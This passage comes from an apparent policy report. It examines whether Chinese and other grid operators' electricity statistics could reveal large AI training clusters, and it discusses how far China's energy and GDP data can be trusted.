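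The two kinds of data would be most useful together for finding training clusters. Efficiency figures for each site would remove much of the uncertainty in converting megawatts to computing capacity, but ITIF's benchmarks would measure reference hardware rather than the machines in a particular building.

The industry's public objections are mostly about fairness. Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) quotes the head of the main trade group complaining that lawmakers had rewritten a bill to "single out the data center industry". He was talking about who pays for grid upgrades, but a survey of data centres alone is open to the same complaint. Warren and Hawley's request partly addresses this by also covering other large electricity users.

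Trade secrecy is a stronger objection than security to publishing data centres' electricity use. A rival can learn more from a data centre's load than from the output and fuel use of individual power stations, which EIA publishes and generating companies have lived with for decades. A rival with a good guess at the chips can estimate from monthly megawatt-hours roughly how much computing a company has and how fast it is adding more. Outsiders who want to monitor AI training would like the figures for the same reason. Security is a weaker objection for the largest sites, because their locations are already on Epoch AI's public maps. For other sites, ERCOT's offer to publish only the county would meet the security concern.

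In ARI's proposal, Maksimov wants AI data centres to report training and inference separately to EIA. NERC already recommends that planners ask owners for a similar breakdown, but her proposal would require owners to answer. EIA could then publish a national total for training, though it would depend on owners reporting accurately.

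## What state-owned grid operators know and publish

China publishes a monthly figure for electricity used by internet data services, the official category for firms whose business is running data centres. The figure for October 2026 was 9.9 TWh, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026), and the National Energy Administration released it on 23 November. The United States has no such monthly figure, and the EIA's nearest equivalent is a proposed annual survey. But the Chinese figure is a single national total, while the grid companies have a load profile for every large customer.

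### Three companies and their meters

State Grid and China Southern Power Grid work mostly through provincial companies. An older official list of grid companies, *电网企业名单*, names 27 subsidiaries of State Grid and five of Southern Grid, in Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. It also names 15 independent local grids, most of them small. The largest is Inner Mongolia Power, which belongs to the regional government and runs the grid in western Inner Mongolia, while a State Grid subsidiary covers the east.

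Horinger and Ulanqab are both in the west, so State Grid doesn't read the meters at the Huawei, VNET and Envision campuses there, which are among the Chinese AI sites that foreign analysts have studied most closely. A complete national list of large loads would need data from all three big companies and perhaps some of the small ones, which is still far fewer companies than an American list would need.

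For a customer with its own transformer, a Chinese grid company typically stores 96 load readings a day, one for each quarter-hour, and it gives each account an industry code. The companies use these records to manage customers individually. In Shenzhen, the city's planning commission (深圳市发展改革委) and the local grid company wrote *深圳市2026年电力负荷管理实施方案*, a plan for reducing demand when power is short. The plan requires them to know the large customers by name. They select customers whose loads add up to 30% of the city's record peak of 24,011 MW, or about 7,200 MW, and call on them to cut demand in six steps of about 1,200 MW each.

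The grid companies know less about what customers do with the power. Wang, Han and Wei (2025) explain in *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* that several Chinese ministries and regional agencies oversee data centre projects, and often approve a project before anyone has planned its grid connection. The grid company typically gets involved when the customer asks to be connected, and relies on the demand the customer declares. It seldom learns how many racks the building will hold or how the owner will cool them. Wang and colleagues say that a centralised grid makes a national register of data centres easier to set up, but that China has made little progress on one. They add that American and European utilities also generally recognise large, dedicated data centres, and mainly miss small ones inside other buildings. For a 174 MW cluster, State Grid's main advantage over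 an American utility is therefore the size of its territory.

Wang and colleagues want grid companies to find unregistered data centres with software that recognises their steady, round-the-clock load. They report accuracy above 85 to 90%, but the evidence is weak because one of the two studies they cite is about estimating a data centre's power from the sound it makes. At that accuracy, false alarms would be an even bigger problem than in a search of satellite images.

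### What reaches Beijing

The National Energy Administration's *能源行业监测统计调查制度* (2018) set out what grid companies had to report to the agency. State Grid and Southern Grid filled in a daily form by 13:00 on the next working day. It had a row for each provincial grid and columns for generation, electricity received from other grids, peak output and highest load. The units were 10 MWh for energy and 10 MW for power. A 174 MW cluster running at full load uses 4,176 MWh a day, so it would have changed a province's daily total by about 418 units. The published monthly national figures go down to only 0.1 TWh, which is 10,000 times the form's energy unit.

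Those rules were in force until July 2021, and the forms may have changed since. These had no entries for individual customers. They also defined electricity use as generation under the grid's dispatch plus electricity received from outside, so a cluster running on its own turbines outside that dispatch would not have appeared in the figures. Western Inner Mongolia had its own row, although Inner Mongolia Power was not among the companies that had to report. State Grid presumably supplied the region's numbers.

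Under the same rules, the administration did not publish the data. It compiled a monthly summary for its own departments and regional offices, and sent the National Bureau of Statistics national averages every ten days and regional generation figures every month.

Other returns have a similar level of detail. *电力企业信息报送规定*, which covers what power companies report to the central planning agency, the energy administration and provincial governments, lists ten subjects for transmission companies. These include network structure, the operation of major lines and costs, but not the load of individual customers. An official in Beijing who wanted to know about one site would probably have to ask the grid company.

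The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, compiles and explains many of the published figures. *能源统计调查制度主要内容*, 国家统计局's outline of its current energy survey, says that associations decide whom their own returns cover. These choices can have a large effect on a series. Official rural electricity use fell 31%, from 971.7 TWh in 2020 to 673.6 TWh in 2021. In reply to a question from the public, 国家统计局 (2024) explained that it had stopped collecting the figure itself and switched to the Council's data, which uses a different definition. An analyst who missed the change could have mistaken the drop for a real fall in demand.

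### Two figures for Chinese data centres

Internet data services used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 44% from a year earlier and close to their total for all of 2024, according to Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026). In April, the Council reported the same growth rate for the first quarter, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption rises steadily amid accelerating green shift* (2026). Growth has since slowed. Use in October was 34.7% higher than a year earlier, and use over the first ten months was 40.8% higher.

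In May the energy administration gave a much larger number for a different category, all of China's computing centres. They used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of national electricity use, according to *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时* (廖, 2026). The announcement also counted 42 clusters of the 10,000-chip class. Global Times (2026) attributes the figures to the administration's first annual report on AI and energy.

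The two figures cover different periods, but 2025 use can be estimated from the growth rates. If 49.4 TWh was a 44% increase, internet data services used 34.3 TWh in the first half of 2025. The same calculation gives 7.35 TWh for October 2025. If October was a typical month for the second half of the year, the category used about 78 TWh in 2025, less than half of 170 TWh.

The most likely reason is that the two figures count different things. China's national classification lists internet data services as one industry and has separate codes for other industries that own data centres. Telecoms companies are among the country's largest data centre owners, and their buildings probably appear mostly under telecoms. A bank's servers would come under finance and a university's under education. The 170 TWh covers data centres and server systems in general, by the definition in the Hong Kong newspaper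 am730 (2026). Wang and colleagues describe the same problem in other countries' statistics. A server room that shares a meter with offices may not appear as a data centre. The press accounts don't break down the 170 TWh by industry, so this explanation is based on the definitions. Part of the total may also be an estimate, since a shared meter can't measure a server room separately.

Estimates by consulting firms also suggest that the narrower series misses a lot. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (2026) puts data centres at 1.2% of Chinese demand in 2025. That is about 124 TWh of the 10,368.2 TWh national total given in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) reports that the research firm Wood Mackenzie expects data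 centres to use 774 TWh in 2030, or 6% of national use, which is triple the current share. That implies a current share of about 2%, or a little over 200 TWh.

The last column below shows each estimate's average load divided by the 32,000 MW of data centre capacity that Rystad Energy counts at the end of 2025.

| Estimate for 2025 | Electricity | Average load | Share of 32,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
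| Internet data services, worked back from 2026 | about 78 TWh | 8,900 MW | 28% |
| Rystad Energy | about 124 TWh | 14,200 MW | 44% |
| National Energy Administration, all computing centres | 170 TWh | 19,400 MW | 61% |
| Wood Mackenzie, "current" share | about 207 TWh | 23,700 MW | 74% |

Capacity grew during the year, so the true rates would be somewhat higher. A national average of 28% would be very low, which is another sign that the "internet data services" category leaves out many data centres. The other three are all possible, but they are not fully independent because consultants tend to use official data as an input.

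The forecasts for 2030 differ more than the estimates for 2025. The administration expects about 800 TWh, close to Wood Mackenzie's figure, while Rystad Energy expects 289 TWh. Part of the gap is because Rystad Energy counts only announced projects, and it expects more to follow.

If the 42 clusters are near the minimum size, they account for under 4% of the 170 TWh. At 17.4 MW for every 10,000 H100s, they would draw about 730 MW and use at most 6.4 TWh a year. Rystad Energy says that AI and high-performance computing make up 39% of China's data centre capacity this year. Many AI chips must therefore be in clusters far above the minimum or in smaller groups that the administration didn't count. From the count alone, an outsider can't tell where the clusters are, who owns them or which chips they use, and an undeclared cluster might not be among them.

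### One cluster against the totals

A 174 MW site, about the load of 100,000 H100s, uses 0.129 TWh in a 31-day month at full load. The table compares four published totals with the site's use over the same periods.

| Published total | Period | Amount | Share of a 174 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| National electricity use | October 2026 | 870.9 TWh | 0.015% |
| Internet data services | October 2026 | 9.9 TWh | 1.3% |
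| Computing centres in Zhejiang | January to March 2026 | 1.529 TWh | 25% |
| Data centres in Shenzhen | 1 to 27 May 2026 | 0.273 TWh | 41% |

The whole cluster would add only about one unit to the last digit of the national figure. If it ran at 60 to 80% of capacity, it would use 0.08 to 0.10 TWh, and rounding alone could hide most of that.

The site is also too small to stand out in the internet data services figure, even if the grid company put it in that category. Use in October was about 2.55 TWh higher than a year earlier, equal to the full load of about 20 such clusters, so the category has been adding the equivalent of one every two and a half weeks or so. A new cluster would raise the annual growth rate by 1.8 percentage points, but the rate fell by more than nine points between the first half of the year and October, so an analyst who saw growth of 36% instead of 34% would have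 no reason to suspect a secret cluster.

Provincial and city figures are much more useful. State Grid's Zhejiang company provides a total for computing centres in a province of more than 60 million people. *Zhejiang's Q1 2026 Computing Center Electricity Consumption Surges 26.43% YoY* (SMM, 2026) attributes the year-on-year rise mainly to large and very large projects. The increase was 0.32 TWh, an average of 148 MW over the quarter. One new 174 MW site running at 60 to 80% of capacity would draw 104 to 139 MW, so it could explain most of the increase, but several ordinary data centres could explain it equally well.

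Data centres in Shenzhen used 20.12% more electricity over 27 days than in the same period a year earlier, according to 陈 (2026), in *算力用电创新高 多地加码新能源,绿电直连新政开启消纳新模式*. The increase was 0.046 TWh, or about 70 MW around the clock. A new 174 MW cluster can't have run at full load throughout that period unless other data centres cut their use by about 100 MW. Growth was fastest in Guangming district, at 85.31%, so an analyst would look there first for new sites. The figures cover only sites that the grid company counts as data centres, so a cluster registered as a factory could be missing from them.

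The local growth rates are far below the 44% for internet data services nationwide in the first half. The rate was 20% in Shenzhen and 26% in Zhejiang, and the 307 data centres that 陈 mentions in Guangdong used 18.48% more electricity in the first four months. Data centres may be growing faster elsewhere. Over the past three years, computing centres' electricity use grew by an average of 66.5% a year in the Inner Mongolia hub, according to am730, and by 33.3% in the hub around Beijing. Alternatively, the grid companies may be classifying a growing share of data centres as internet data services, in which case the national series overstates the growth in computing.

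Chinese grid companies publish local figures irregularly, often to show how well they are serving an industry. 王, 许 and 刘 (2026) describe how Guangdong Grid, a subsidiary of Southern Grid, built three large substations for 22 computing projects in the city of Shaoguan. The finished projects should hold 120,000 standard racks and 180,000 petaflops of AI computing capacity. Chinese statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kW, so the racks come to about 300 MW. A foreign analyst can learn from this which city to study in satellite images and roughly how much capacity to expect.

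Some published figures are more detailed still. In July the Chinese press reported that the port of Yangpu, on Hainan, had used 12.146 million kWh in the first half of the year, an average load of 2.8 MW, or about a sixtieth of the 174 MW site. Guangzhou's statistics bureau, 广州市统计局, publishes the city's annual electricity use by industry in units of 10,000 kWh, an amount a 174 MW site uses in under four minutes. Its tables for 2022 and 2023 cover dozens of industries, including instrument making and machinery repair. A large new cluster could be easy to see in these tables, but only a year or more after it started running.

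### Who can look up one site

Chinese authorities have several ways to get data on a particular site. For example, Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), ordered that 2026 energy inspections include computing sites with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 MW. The notice lists the organisations to be inspected. But the inspections check energy efficiency, and inspectors can visit only the sites they know about.

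Article 28 of China's Statistics Law, which 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) reprints, bars anyone from releasing survey data that identify a single respondent or allow others to infer who it is, and from using such data for anything except statistics. The rule is close to the American statute that would keep EIA's survey responses confidential, so it does little to explain why the two countries publish different things. It might, however, lead a city with one giant data centre to withhold its total.

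Grid companies also keep operating records, which they collect to run the network and send bills. The state can ask for these records, and State Grid has already searched them for hidden bitcoin mines. Outsiders can't get them. Chinese citizens may request information from government bodies, but state secrets and trade secrets are exempt, and a data centre's load could easily count as a trade secret. An American who wants one customer's meter readings faces much the same obstacle.

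### Is state ownership the reason?

State ownership does not explain why China's grid companies publish so little, because other state-owned companies publish more. The Tennessee Valley Authority is owned by the US federal government, yet its hourly demand is public, its board meetings are open, and it is subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The two companies whose meters provide Ireland's quarterly data centre figures are also state-owned.

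France's transmission company, RTE, belongs to EDF, the national power company, and to other public investors. It publishes national and regional demand every quarter of an hour, in near real time. A 174 MW site would be too small to notice in those figures, because national demand is usually between 30,000 and 80,000 MW. But France also publishes annual electricity use by municipality and broad sector. Most French municipalities are villages or small towns, where a cluster of that size would use more electricity than everyone else combined, so it would show up in the tables unless confidentiality rules kept the figure out.

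The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) is the closest comparison to State Grid. The South Korean government and a state development bank own 51% of it. KEPCO owns the transmission and distribution lines, reads the meters and sells nearly all the country's electricity, so its customer data are at least as complete as State Grid's. Yet it publishes monthly sales for every city, county and urban district by tariff type and industry, with the number of customers in each group.

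The same cluster is much easier to find in these figures. South Korea uses roughly 550 TWh a year across about 230 districts, an average of 0.2 TWh per district per month. A 174 MW site at full load would add about 65% to an average district's use. An analyst could see the month it started and the tariff class it joined, and would need to search only one district for the building. The jump could still come from a chip factory, since South Korea has some of the world's largest, but the industry table should help to tell them apart.

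Laws on disclosure explain these differences better than ownership does. South Korea requires public bodies by law to open their data, France has required energy companies to supply local figures since the 2010s, and American federal agencies have to answer information requests. KEPCO is also listed on the New York Stock Exchange and has to report to investors. China's grid companies record an address and an industry code for each account, so tables like KEPCO's would be possible, but the government has chosen not to publish them, or at least not regularly. These examples show that an analyst can't infer how much a grid company publishes from who owns it. They are too few to show that ownership has no effect, and some state-owned grids elsewhere publish less than China does.

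Chinese officials have an advantage over American ones because they have few companies to ask. A private national monopoly would offer the same advantage if the government could legally demand its records. South Korea's government could find every customer above 10 MW by asking one company, but the public would still see only district totals.

The table puts the main records of the three countries side by side.

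| Country | Record | Detail | Delay | Legal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Internet data services | One national total a month, to 0.1 TWh | Two to four weeks | Anyone |
| China | Local data centre use | Some provinces and cities, at irregular times | Days to a month | Anyone |
| China | Customer's meter | Every 15 minutes | Almost none | The grid company, and authorities that ask it |
| United States | Hourly demand | Balancing area or zone | Hours to a day | Anyone |
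| United States | Utility's sales | One utility, by broad customer category | Two months to the next autumn | Anyone |
| United States | Customer's meter | Every 15 to 60 minutes | Almost none | The utility, and regulators in a case, usually under seal |
| South Korea | National demand | Every five minutes | Minutes | Anyone |
| South Korea | KEPCO's sales | District, by tariff and by industry, each month | One to two months | Anyone |
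| South Korea | Customer's meter | Every 15 minutes | Almost none | KEPCO, and others with the customer's consent |

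## How far China's electricity figures can be trusted

Chinese economic statistics have a poor reputation abroad, but the electricity figures are trusted more than most, and at the national level they seem to deserve it. However, two widely cited totals for 2025 differ by more than the 170 TWh that all of China's computing centres used that year, and officials have at times had reasons to overstate or understate the figures.

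### Counting electricity twice

China measures electricity both where it is used and where it is generated. The National Energy Administration publishes the consumption total. Most of it comes from meters, as grid companies add up what they billed to each industry. Companies themselves report the power that never appears on a customer's bill, such as what power stations use, what is lost on the wires, and what factories generate and use on site. China Information News' *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026) gives the 2025 total as 10,368.2 TWh, with industry and construction using 64% of it.

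The National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局) counts output by surveying firms. Under its *能源统计报表制度* (2024), industrial companies report the energy they buy, use, produce and hold in stock. Separate forms cover small firms' output and large energy users outside industry. China normally defines a large energy user as one that uses at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, an average load of about 9 MW if it is all electricity. The owner of a 174 MW cluster would be far above that threshold, so the bureau should have data on its energy use, provided the owner files the form.

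The National Bureau of Statistics of China's monthly output figures cover only firms with revenue above 20 million yuan a year. Those firms generated 9,715.9 TWh in 2025, 2.2% more than in 2024, according to China Information News' *2025年12月份能源生产稳定增长* (2026). The bureau's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives a full count of 10,575.3 TWh, up 4.8%. The difference of 859 TWh is five times what all computing centres used. Ember's *China Methodology* (2026) explains that the monthly series leaves out small producers, including most rooftop solar. Total solar output grew by 39.8% in 2025, so a series that misses much of it understates growth. Enerdata, an energy data company, attributes the lower figure to the exclusion of firms generating power for themselves, which is a less convincing explanation.

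Analysts can go wrong even if they use only the monthly series. Ember points out that the sample grows as more firms pass the revenue threshold, and that the bureau calculates growth rates from the larger sample. The bureau first put these firms' 2024 output at about 9,418 TWh. Comparing that with the 2025 figure gives growth of 3.2% instead of 2.2%, a difference of about 90 TWh.

### The missing 192 TWh

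Ember, an energy think tank, puts China's electricity demand in 2025 at about 10,560 TWh, which is 192 TWh, or 1.9%, above the energy administration's total. A reader who knows how much electricity computing centres use might suspect that some of it has been hidden from the official figure.

| Total for 2025 | Amount | Growth | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, net demand | over 9,500 TWh | 5.1% | Use, after deductions such as power stations' own use |
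| Statistics bureau, monthly output series | 9,715.9 TWh | 2.2% | Generation by larger firms |
| Energy administration, consumption | 10,368.2 TWh | 5.0% | Use, including power stations' own use and line losses |
| Ember, demand | about 10,560 TWh | 5.0% | Generation plus net imports |
| Statistics bureau, annual output | 10,575.3 TWh | 4.8% | Generation by all firms |

Ember's *Data Methodology* calculates demand as total production plus net imports, rather than from meter readings. Production is gross, so it includes the electricity that power stations use themselves. Ember's demand figure for China is only 15 TWh below the bureau's figure for annual output, a gap roughly equal to China's net exports.

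Like gross production, China's official electricity consumption figure includes power stations' own use and line losses. Without those, the figure would be hundreds of terawatt-hours lower and much nearer the total in IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, which is for net demand.

The remaining explanation is that Chinese organisations disagree about how much thermal power the country generates. Ember notes that the China Electricity Council's figure is consistently lower than the bureau's annual one. In 2019, for example, the bureau counted about 5,220 TWh of thermal power and the Council about 5,045 TWh. That difference of 175 TWh accounted for nearly all of the gap between their totals for all generation. The bureau's definition of thermal power includes electricity from residual heat, pressure and gas, which steelworks and cement plants often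 make in small generators and use on site. The Council most likely misses some of these generators. The official consumption total probably follows the Council's coverage, in which case it also leaves out the factories' use of that power.

The gap between the bureau's output figure and official consumption existed long before the AI boom. Output exceeded consumption by about 278 TWh, or 3.7% of output, in 2019 and by 207 TWh, or 2%, in 2025. If China had been leaving a large and growing amount of computing out of the consumption total, the gap should have widened. Switchgear Magazine also reports Ember's estimate that Chinese demand rose by 503 TWh, or 5.0%, the same rate as in the energy administration's release. Ember builds its estimates largely from the bureau's data, which limits how much this agreement confirms.

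A cluster with its own gas turbines could still fall into this gap. Its owner might report the turbines' output to the bureau, while the grid company recorded nothing.

### Why readings are harder to fake than reports

A false meter reading is hard to keep up because somebody loses money on it. A factory won't pay for power it didn't use, and a grid company has to account for the power it buys as sales or losses. Electricity also can't be quietly stockpiled in a yard for six months, as coal can. Central Banking's *Dallas Fed research questions Chinese growth data* describes how the economists Janet Koech and Jian Wang used industrial electricity consumption as a stand-in for production because they thought it was less open to political interference than output data.

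Officials and managers can more easily change the reports they build from those readings. In June 2012 The New York Times published claims by executives in China's power industry that officials were hiding an economic slowdown. According to the Taipei Times (2012), local and provincial officials had forced power plant managers not to tell Beijing how far demand had fallen. The Fiscal Times' *China's Economy Down More Than We Thought* (2012) adds that managers were ordered to report declines as zero change. One executive with access to grid data for Shandong and Jiangsu, two of China's biggest industrial provinces, said electricity use in both had dropped by more than 10% in a year. The statistics bureau replied that the claims were "not rooted in evidence", according to The Daily Beast's *Chinese Stats May Hide Slowdown* (2012).

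The sources were anonymous, and nobody published true figures to compare with the official ones. The journalists' one piece of physical evidence was unsold coal, and UPI (2012) reports a record of more than 9.5 million tons of it at the port of Qinhuangdao. But coal was also piling up because hydropower output was rising quickly and cheap imported coal was arriving. If the executives were right, the officials had falsified the reports while the grid companies' own data still showed the drop. The central government could have found the drop by asking for those data, but foreign analysts with only the published totals could not.

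Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice* notes that local governments have had incentives to distort electricity data both upward and downward. In 2010, several provinces about to miss their energy-saving targets cut off power to factories, many of which switched to diesel generators. The grid's meters correctly recorded a fall in sales but did not count the electricity the factories generated themselves.

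The checks on companies' returns were fairly light, at least on paper. Under the 2018 rules of the National Energy Administration (国家能源局), a company first reviewed its own figures, with software to flag implausible ones, and then a department in Beijing reviewed them again. A false figure that looked plausible would probably have passed. The National Bureau of Statistics does catch some false reporting. In notes to its 2025 communiqué, it attributes changes in its data on industry, profits and investment partly to "statistical law enforcement", meaning action against misreporting. Its table of energy output has no such note, which is mild evidence that it found less to correct there.

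Changing what a figure covers can have a larger effect than falsifying it. Official rural electricity use, for example, fell 31% in 2021 when its coverage changed. According to China's National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局), the old series covered production and household use in the countryside, apart from state-owned units, while the new one covers only farming and rural households. Village factories therefore dropped out of the series, though they presumably kept using electricity.

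### The coal revision

China's largest known error in energy data was in its coal figures. After an economic census for 2013, the bureau raised its figures for coal consumption in earlier years by as much as 17%. The figure for 2012 rose by about 600 million tonnes, more than 70% of annual US coal use. Carbon Pulse's *China’s coal use up to 17% higher than reported* (2015) puts the increase for 2013 at 400 to 600 million tonnes.

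EIA, the US energy statistics agency, compared the old and new series for China's coal by energy content, which allows for differences in coal quality. It found that consumption between 2000 and 2013 was up to 14% higher in the new series and production up to 7% higher, according to *China's coal burn rate has just been upped dramatically*. Fortune (2015) left out "up to" and reported 14% as the figure for the whole period.

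Part of the error was honest undercounting. Physics Today's *China burns more coal than previously reported* (2015) says the census revealed gaps in the data, particularly from small companies and factories. *How China produced more coal than it thought in 2013* (2015), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, also describes deliberate misreporting. Many mines that the government ordered to close in the 1990s kept operating and hid their output from the statistics. Around 2010 to 2012, provinces that were missing their targets for energy use per unit of GDP altered their numbers.

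The same census led the bureau to raise its figure for 2013 electricity output by only 0.6%, from about 5,398 to 5,432 TWh. A small revision is roughly what one would expect, because most electricity passes through a few grid companies that bill for it, whereas small mines can sell coal to small factories for cash. Even so, 0.6% of today's consumption is more than 60 TWh, over a third of what all of China's computing centres use.

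The bureau published the coal revision but did little to draw attention to it. The census results came out in February 2015 and some of the revised series in May. EIA's analysis followed in September, and the revision reached a wide audience only in November, when The New York Times reported it.

### Checks from satellites

Researchers can check China's energy statistics against satellite data, which Chinese officials can't edit. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Hajime Akimoto and his colleagues compared the statistics for 1996 to 2003 with satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that comes mostly from burning fuel. The national statistics showed coal use falling in the late 1990s, which didn't fit the readings over the industrial north. The sum of the provinces' own statistics fitted better. The National Bureau of Statistics later raised its national coal figures for several of those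 years.

In 2018 Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond tested a newer kind of record, the readings from monitors on the chimneys of coal power stations. After China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide in July 2014, the monitors showed concentrations falling by about 14% on average. Satellite data broadly supported the falls where the new limits were moderate, but did not confirm the large falls that plants reported in the regions with the strictest limits. The doubtful figures came from automatic instruments, which shows that a meter can be tampered with when its owner has a strong reason to cheat.

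Neither study tested electricity data directly, and the method would work less well for that purpose now. Modern filters remove most of these gases, so a power station can burn more coal while its plume shrinks. Hydropower, nuclear, wind and solar power, which produce no plume, made up about 40% of Chinese output in 2025. Carbon dioxide is also hard to use for a national check because it mixes through the whole atmosphere. Physics Today notes that the coal revision, equal to almost a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, didn't change scientists' estimates of how much of the gas was in the air. Even a perfect satellite estimate of a power station's output would not show who used the electricity.

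### What China has stopped publishing

Since 2023 China has withdrawn or narrowed several economic series, often when the figures looked bad. The bureau suspended its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after it reached a record 21.3%, and resumed it in January 2024 with students excluded. In August 2024 the stock exchanges stopped publishing foreigners' daily net purchases of Chinese shares.

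In energy, the clearest sign that China is publishing less data is in the investment figures. The rating agency 联合资信 (2026), in *2026 年电力行业分析*, charts investment in wind and solar power using the Council's data. For 2024 and 2025 it gives only a combined figure for all non-fossil power, including hydropower, and notes that it could not obtain the separate data. The Council may have stopped publishing the breakdown, or the agency may have failed to get it.

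China still publishes its main electricity series. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reports output for larger firms, as in *Energy Production from January to February 2026* (2026), and the energy administration reports monthly consumption. China Daily's *Power consumption remains above 1t kWh* (2026) gives the August figure, 1.03 trillion kWh, along with a record national peak load of 1,560,000 MW and the Council's growth rates for individual branches of manufacturing. Officials published the August figure even though total growth was only 1.7%, which they attributed partly to weather that reduced household use, so electricity figures don't seem to be published only when the news is good.

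According to Ember, the research project Carbon Monitor estimates China's daily generation from Council data that are not public. Researchers with the right contacts can therefore see more detail than the monthly releases give.

### Errors in a total and errors about a site

The official consumption total is probably right to within a few per cent, which is accurate enough for most questions about China's economy but not for finding one cluster. A 174 MW site at full load uses 1.52 TWh a year. The official figure and Ember's differ by 192 TWh, as much as 126 such sites would use in a year. Even a 1% error in the official figure would equal the annual use of 68 sites.

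The same percentage error matters less in local figures because they cover less electricity use. If Zhejiang's first-quarter total for computing centres were wrong by 10%, the error would be about 70 MW, or half to two-thirds of what a 174 MW site would typically draw. That is enough to make the quarter's growth look like a new cluster or to hide part of a real one. An analyst who relies on such a figure needs to know whether the grid company changed its list of computing centres during the year, which the published growth rate doesn't show.

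A government that wanted to hide a cluster would have little reason to falsify any of these totals. The grid company could register the site as an electronics factory or a telecoms building and bill it correctly. The figures for national consumption, the province's sales and the power stations' output would all be accurate, and only the data centre series would be wrong.

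## Electricity as a check on China's growth figures

In March 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party chief of Liaoning, an industrial province in north-east China, told the American ambassador, Clark Randt, over dinner that figures for gross domestic product (GDP) were "man-made" and unreliable. According to VOA's *Top Chinese Official Quoted Calling Economic Data 'Man-Made'*, Randt recorded this in a cable that WikiLeaks later published. Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, quotes the cable's list of the three figures Li preferred: electricity use, rail cargo and bank lending. Electricity use had risen by 10% in Liaoning the year before. Rail cargo figures were fairly accurate because the railways charge by weight, and Li preferred lending figures because banks charge interest on loans.

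The Economist turned the remark into an index in 2010, and Li became premier in 2013. The Li Keqiang index has no single set of weights. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) treats it as a plain average of the three growth rates, while one version from Bloomberg gives electricity and loans 40% each and rail freight 20%.

### From electricity growth to GDP growth

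The usual way to turn electricity use into an estimate of economic growth is a formula with two numbers taken from past years:

GDP growth = constant + coefficient × growth in electricity use

The constant is GDP growth when electricity use is flat. The coefficient is how much GDP growth rises with each extra percentage point of electricity growth. An analyst estimates both from earlier data, enters this year's electricity growth, and compares the result with the official GDP growth figure.

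A simpler version drops the constant and calculates GDP growth by dividing electricity growth by the elasticity of electricity demand, which is the percentage by which electricity use rises when GDP rises by 1%. David Fridley, a China specialist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculated that the elasticity averaged 1.09 from 2005 to 2013, according to Resilience's *Chinese energy figures suggest much slower growth than advertised*. But it fell to 0.60 in 2008 and 0.51 in 2014.

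The elasticity changes mainly because of the mix of industries. Industry and construction use 64% of China's electricity but produce a little over a third of its GDP, while services use about a fifth and produce well over half. Suppose that in one year industry grows by 2%, services by 8% and farm output by 3%, while household electricity use stays flat. GDP then grows by about 5.5% and electricity use by 2.8%. If industry instead grows by 8% and services by 2%, GDP grows by only 4.2%, but electricity use grows by 5.5%. A commentary from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, also criticizes Li's method for putting too much weight on industry. It notes that electricity output grew faster than GDP from 2001 to 2007, slower in 2008 and 2009, and faster again in 2010.

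If efficiency gains cut every factory's power use per unit of output by 2% a year, electricity growth would be about two percentage points lower for the same growth in production. Weather also has large effects over short periods, because a hot summer or a mild winter changes household demand much more than it changes output.

Recent figures show how much the choice of elasticity matters. Electricity use grew by 5.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua, up from 2.5% a year earlier. The table divides both rates by five elasticities to estimate GDP growth. The elasticities for 2024 and 2025 are official electricity growth (6.8% and 5.0%) divided by official GDP growth (about 5% in both years).

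| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Implied GDP growth, early 2025 | Implied GDP growth, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2014 | 4.9% | 10.2% |
| 0.60 | 2008 | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| 1.00 | 2025 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 1.09 | Average, 2005–13 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 1.36 | 2024 | 1.8% | 3.8% |

China's official growth rate for the first quarter of 2025 was 5.4%, higher than any figure in that column. A mild winter and the leap day in the same quarter of 2024 both lowered the growth in electricity use, the leap day alone by about one point, so the gap alone doesn't show that officials were inflating GDP.

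A formula with a constant gives steadier estimates. If past data gave a constant of 3 percentage points and a coefficient of 0.4, estimated growth would be 4.0% for early 2025 and 5.1% for early 2026. With a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5, the 2026 estimate would be 4.6% or 5.6%. This modest uncertainty in the coefficient produces a range of one percentage point, while most disputes about Chinese growth are over one or two points.

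Both versions are also partly circular, because analysts estimate the constant and the coefficient from official GDP. If officials had always added two points to growth, the constant would be two points too high and the formula would agree with the official figures. An electricity check of this kind can therefore detect a change in the relation between GDP and electricity, but not a steady exaggeration.

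### Falling energy use in the late 1990s

The modern dispute began with *What is happening to China's GDP statistics?* (Rawski 2001), which compared GDP with total energy use rather than electricity alone. Official figures showed GDP rising by 24.7% between 1997 and 2000 while energy use fell by 12.8%, implying a 30% drop in energy use per unit of output. Rawski found no comparable drop in earlier Asian booms. In Taiwan, for example, GDP grew by about 50% and energy use by 85% between 1967 and 1971. In China, GDP grew by 32% and energy use by 20% between 1987 and 1991.

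Rawski used growth in air travel to set an upper limit on China's economic growth in 1998. Passenger miles on domestic routes grew by only 2.2% that year, even though airlines had cut fares sharply and their well-off customers were getting richer. He argued that the whole economy could not have grown faster than that, whereas the official figure was 7.8%. For 1997 to 2001, he proposed total growth of between 0.4% and 11.4%, against an official 34.5%. He described his figures as "little more than guesses".

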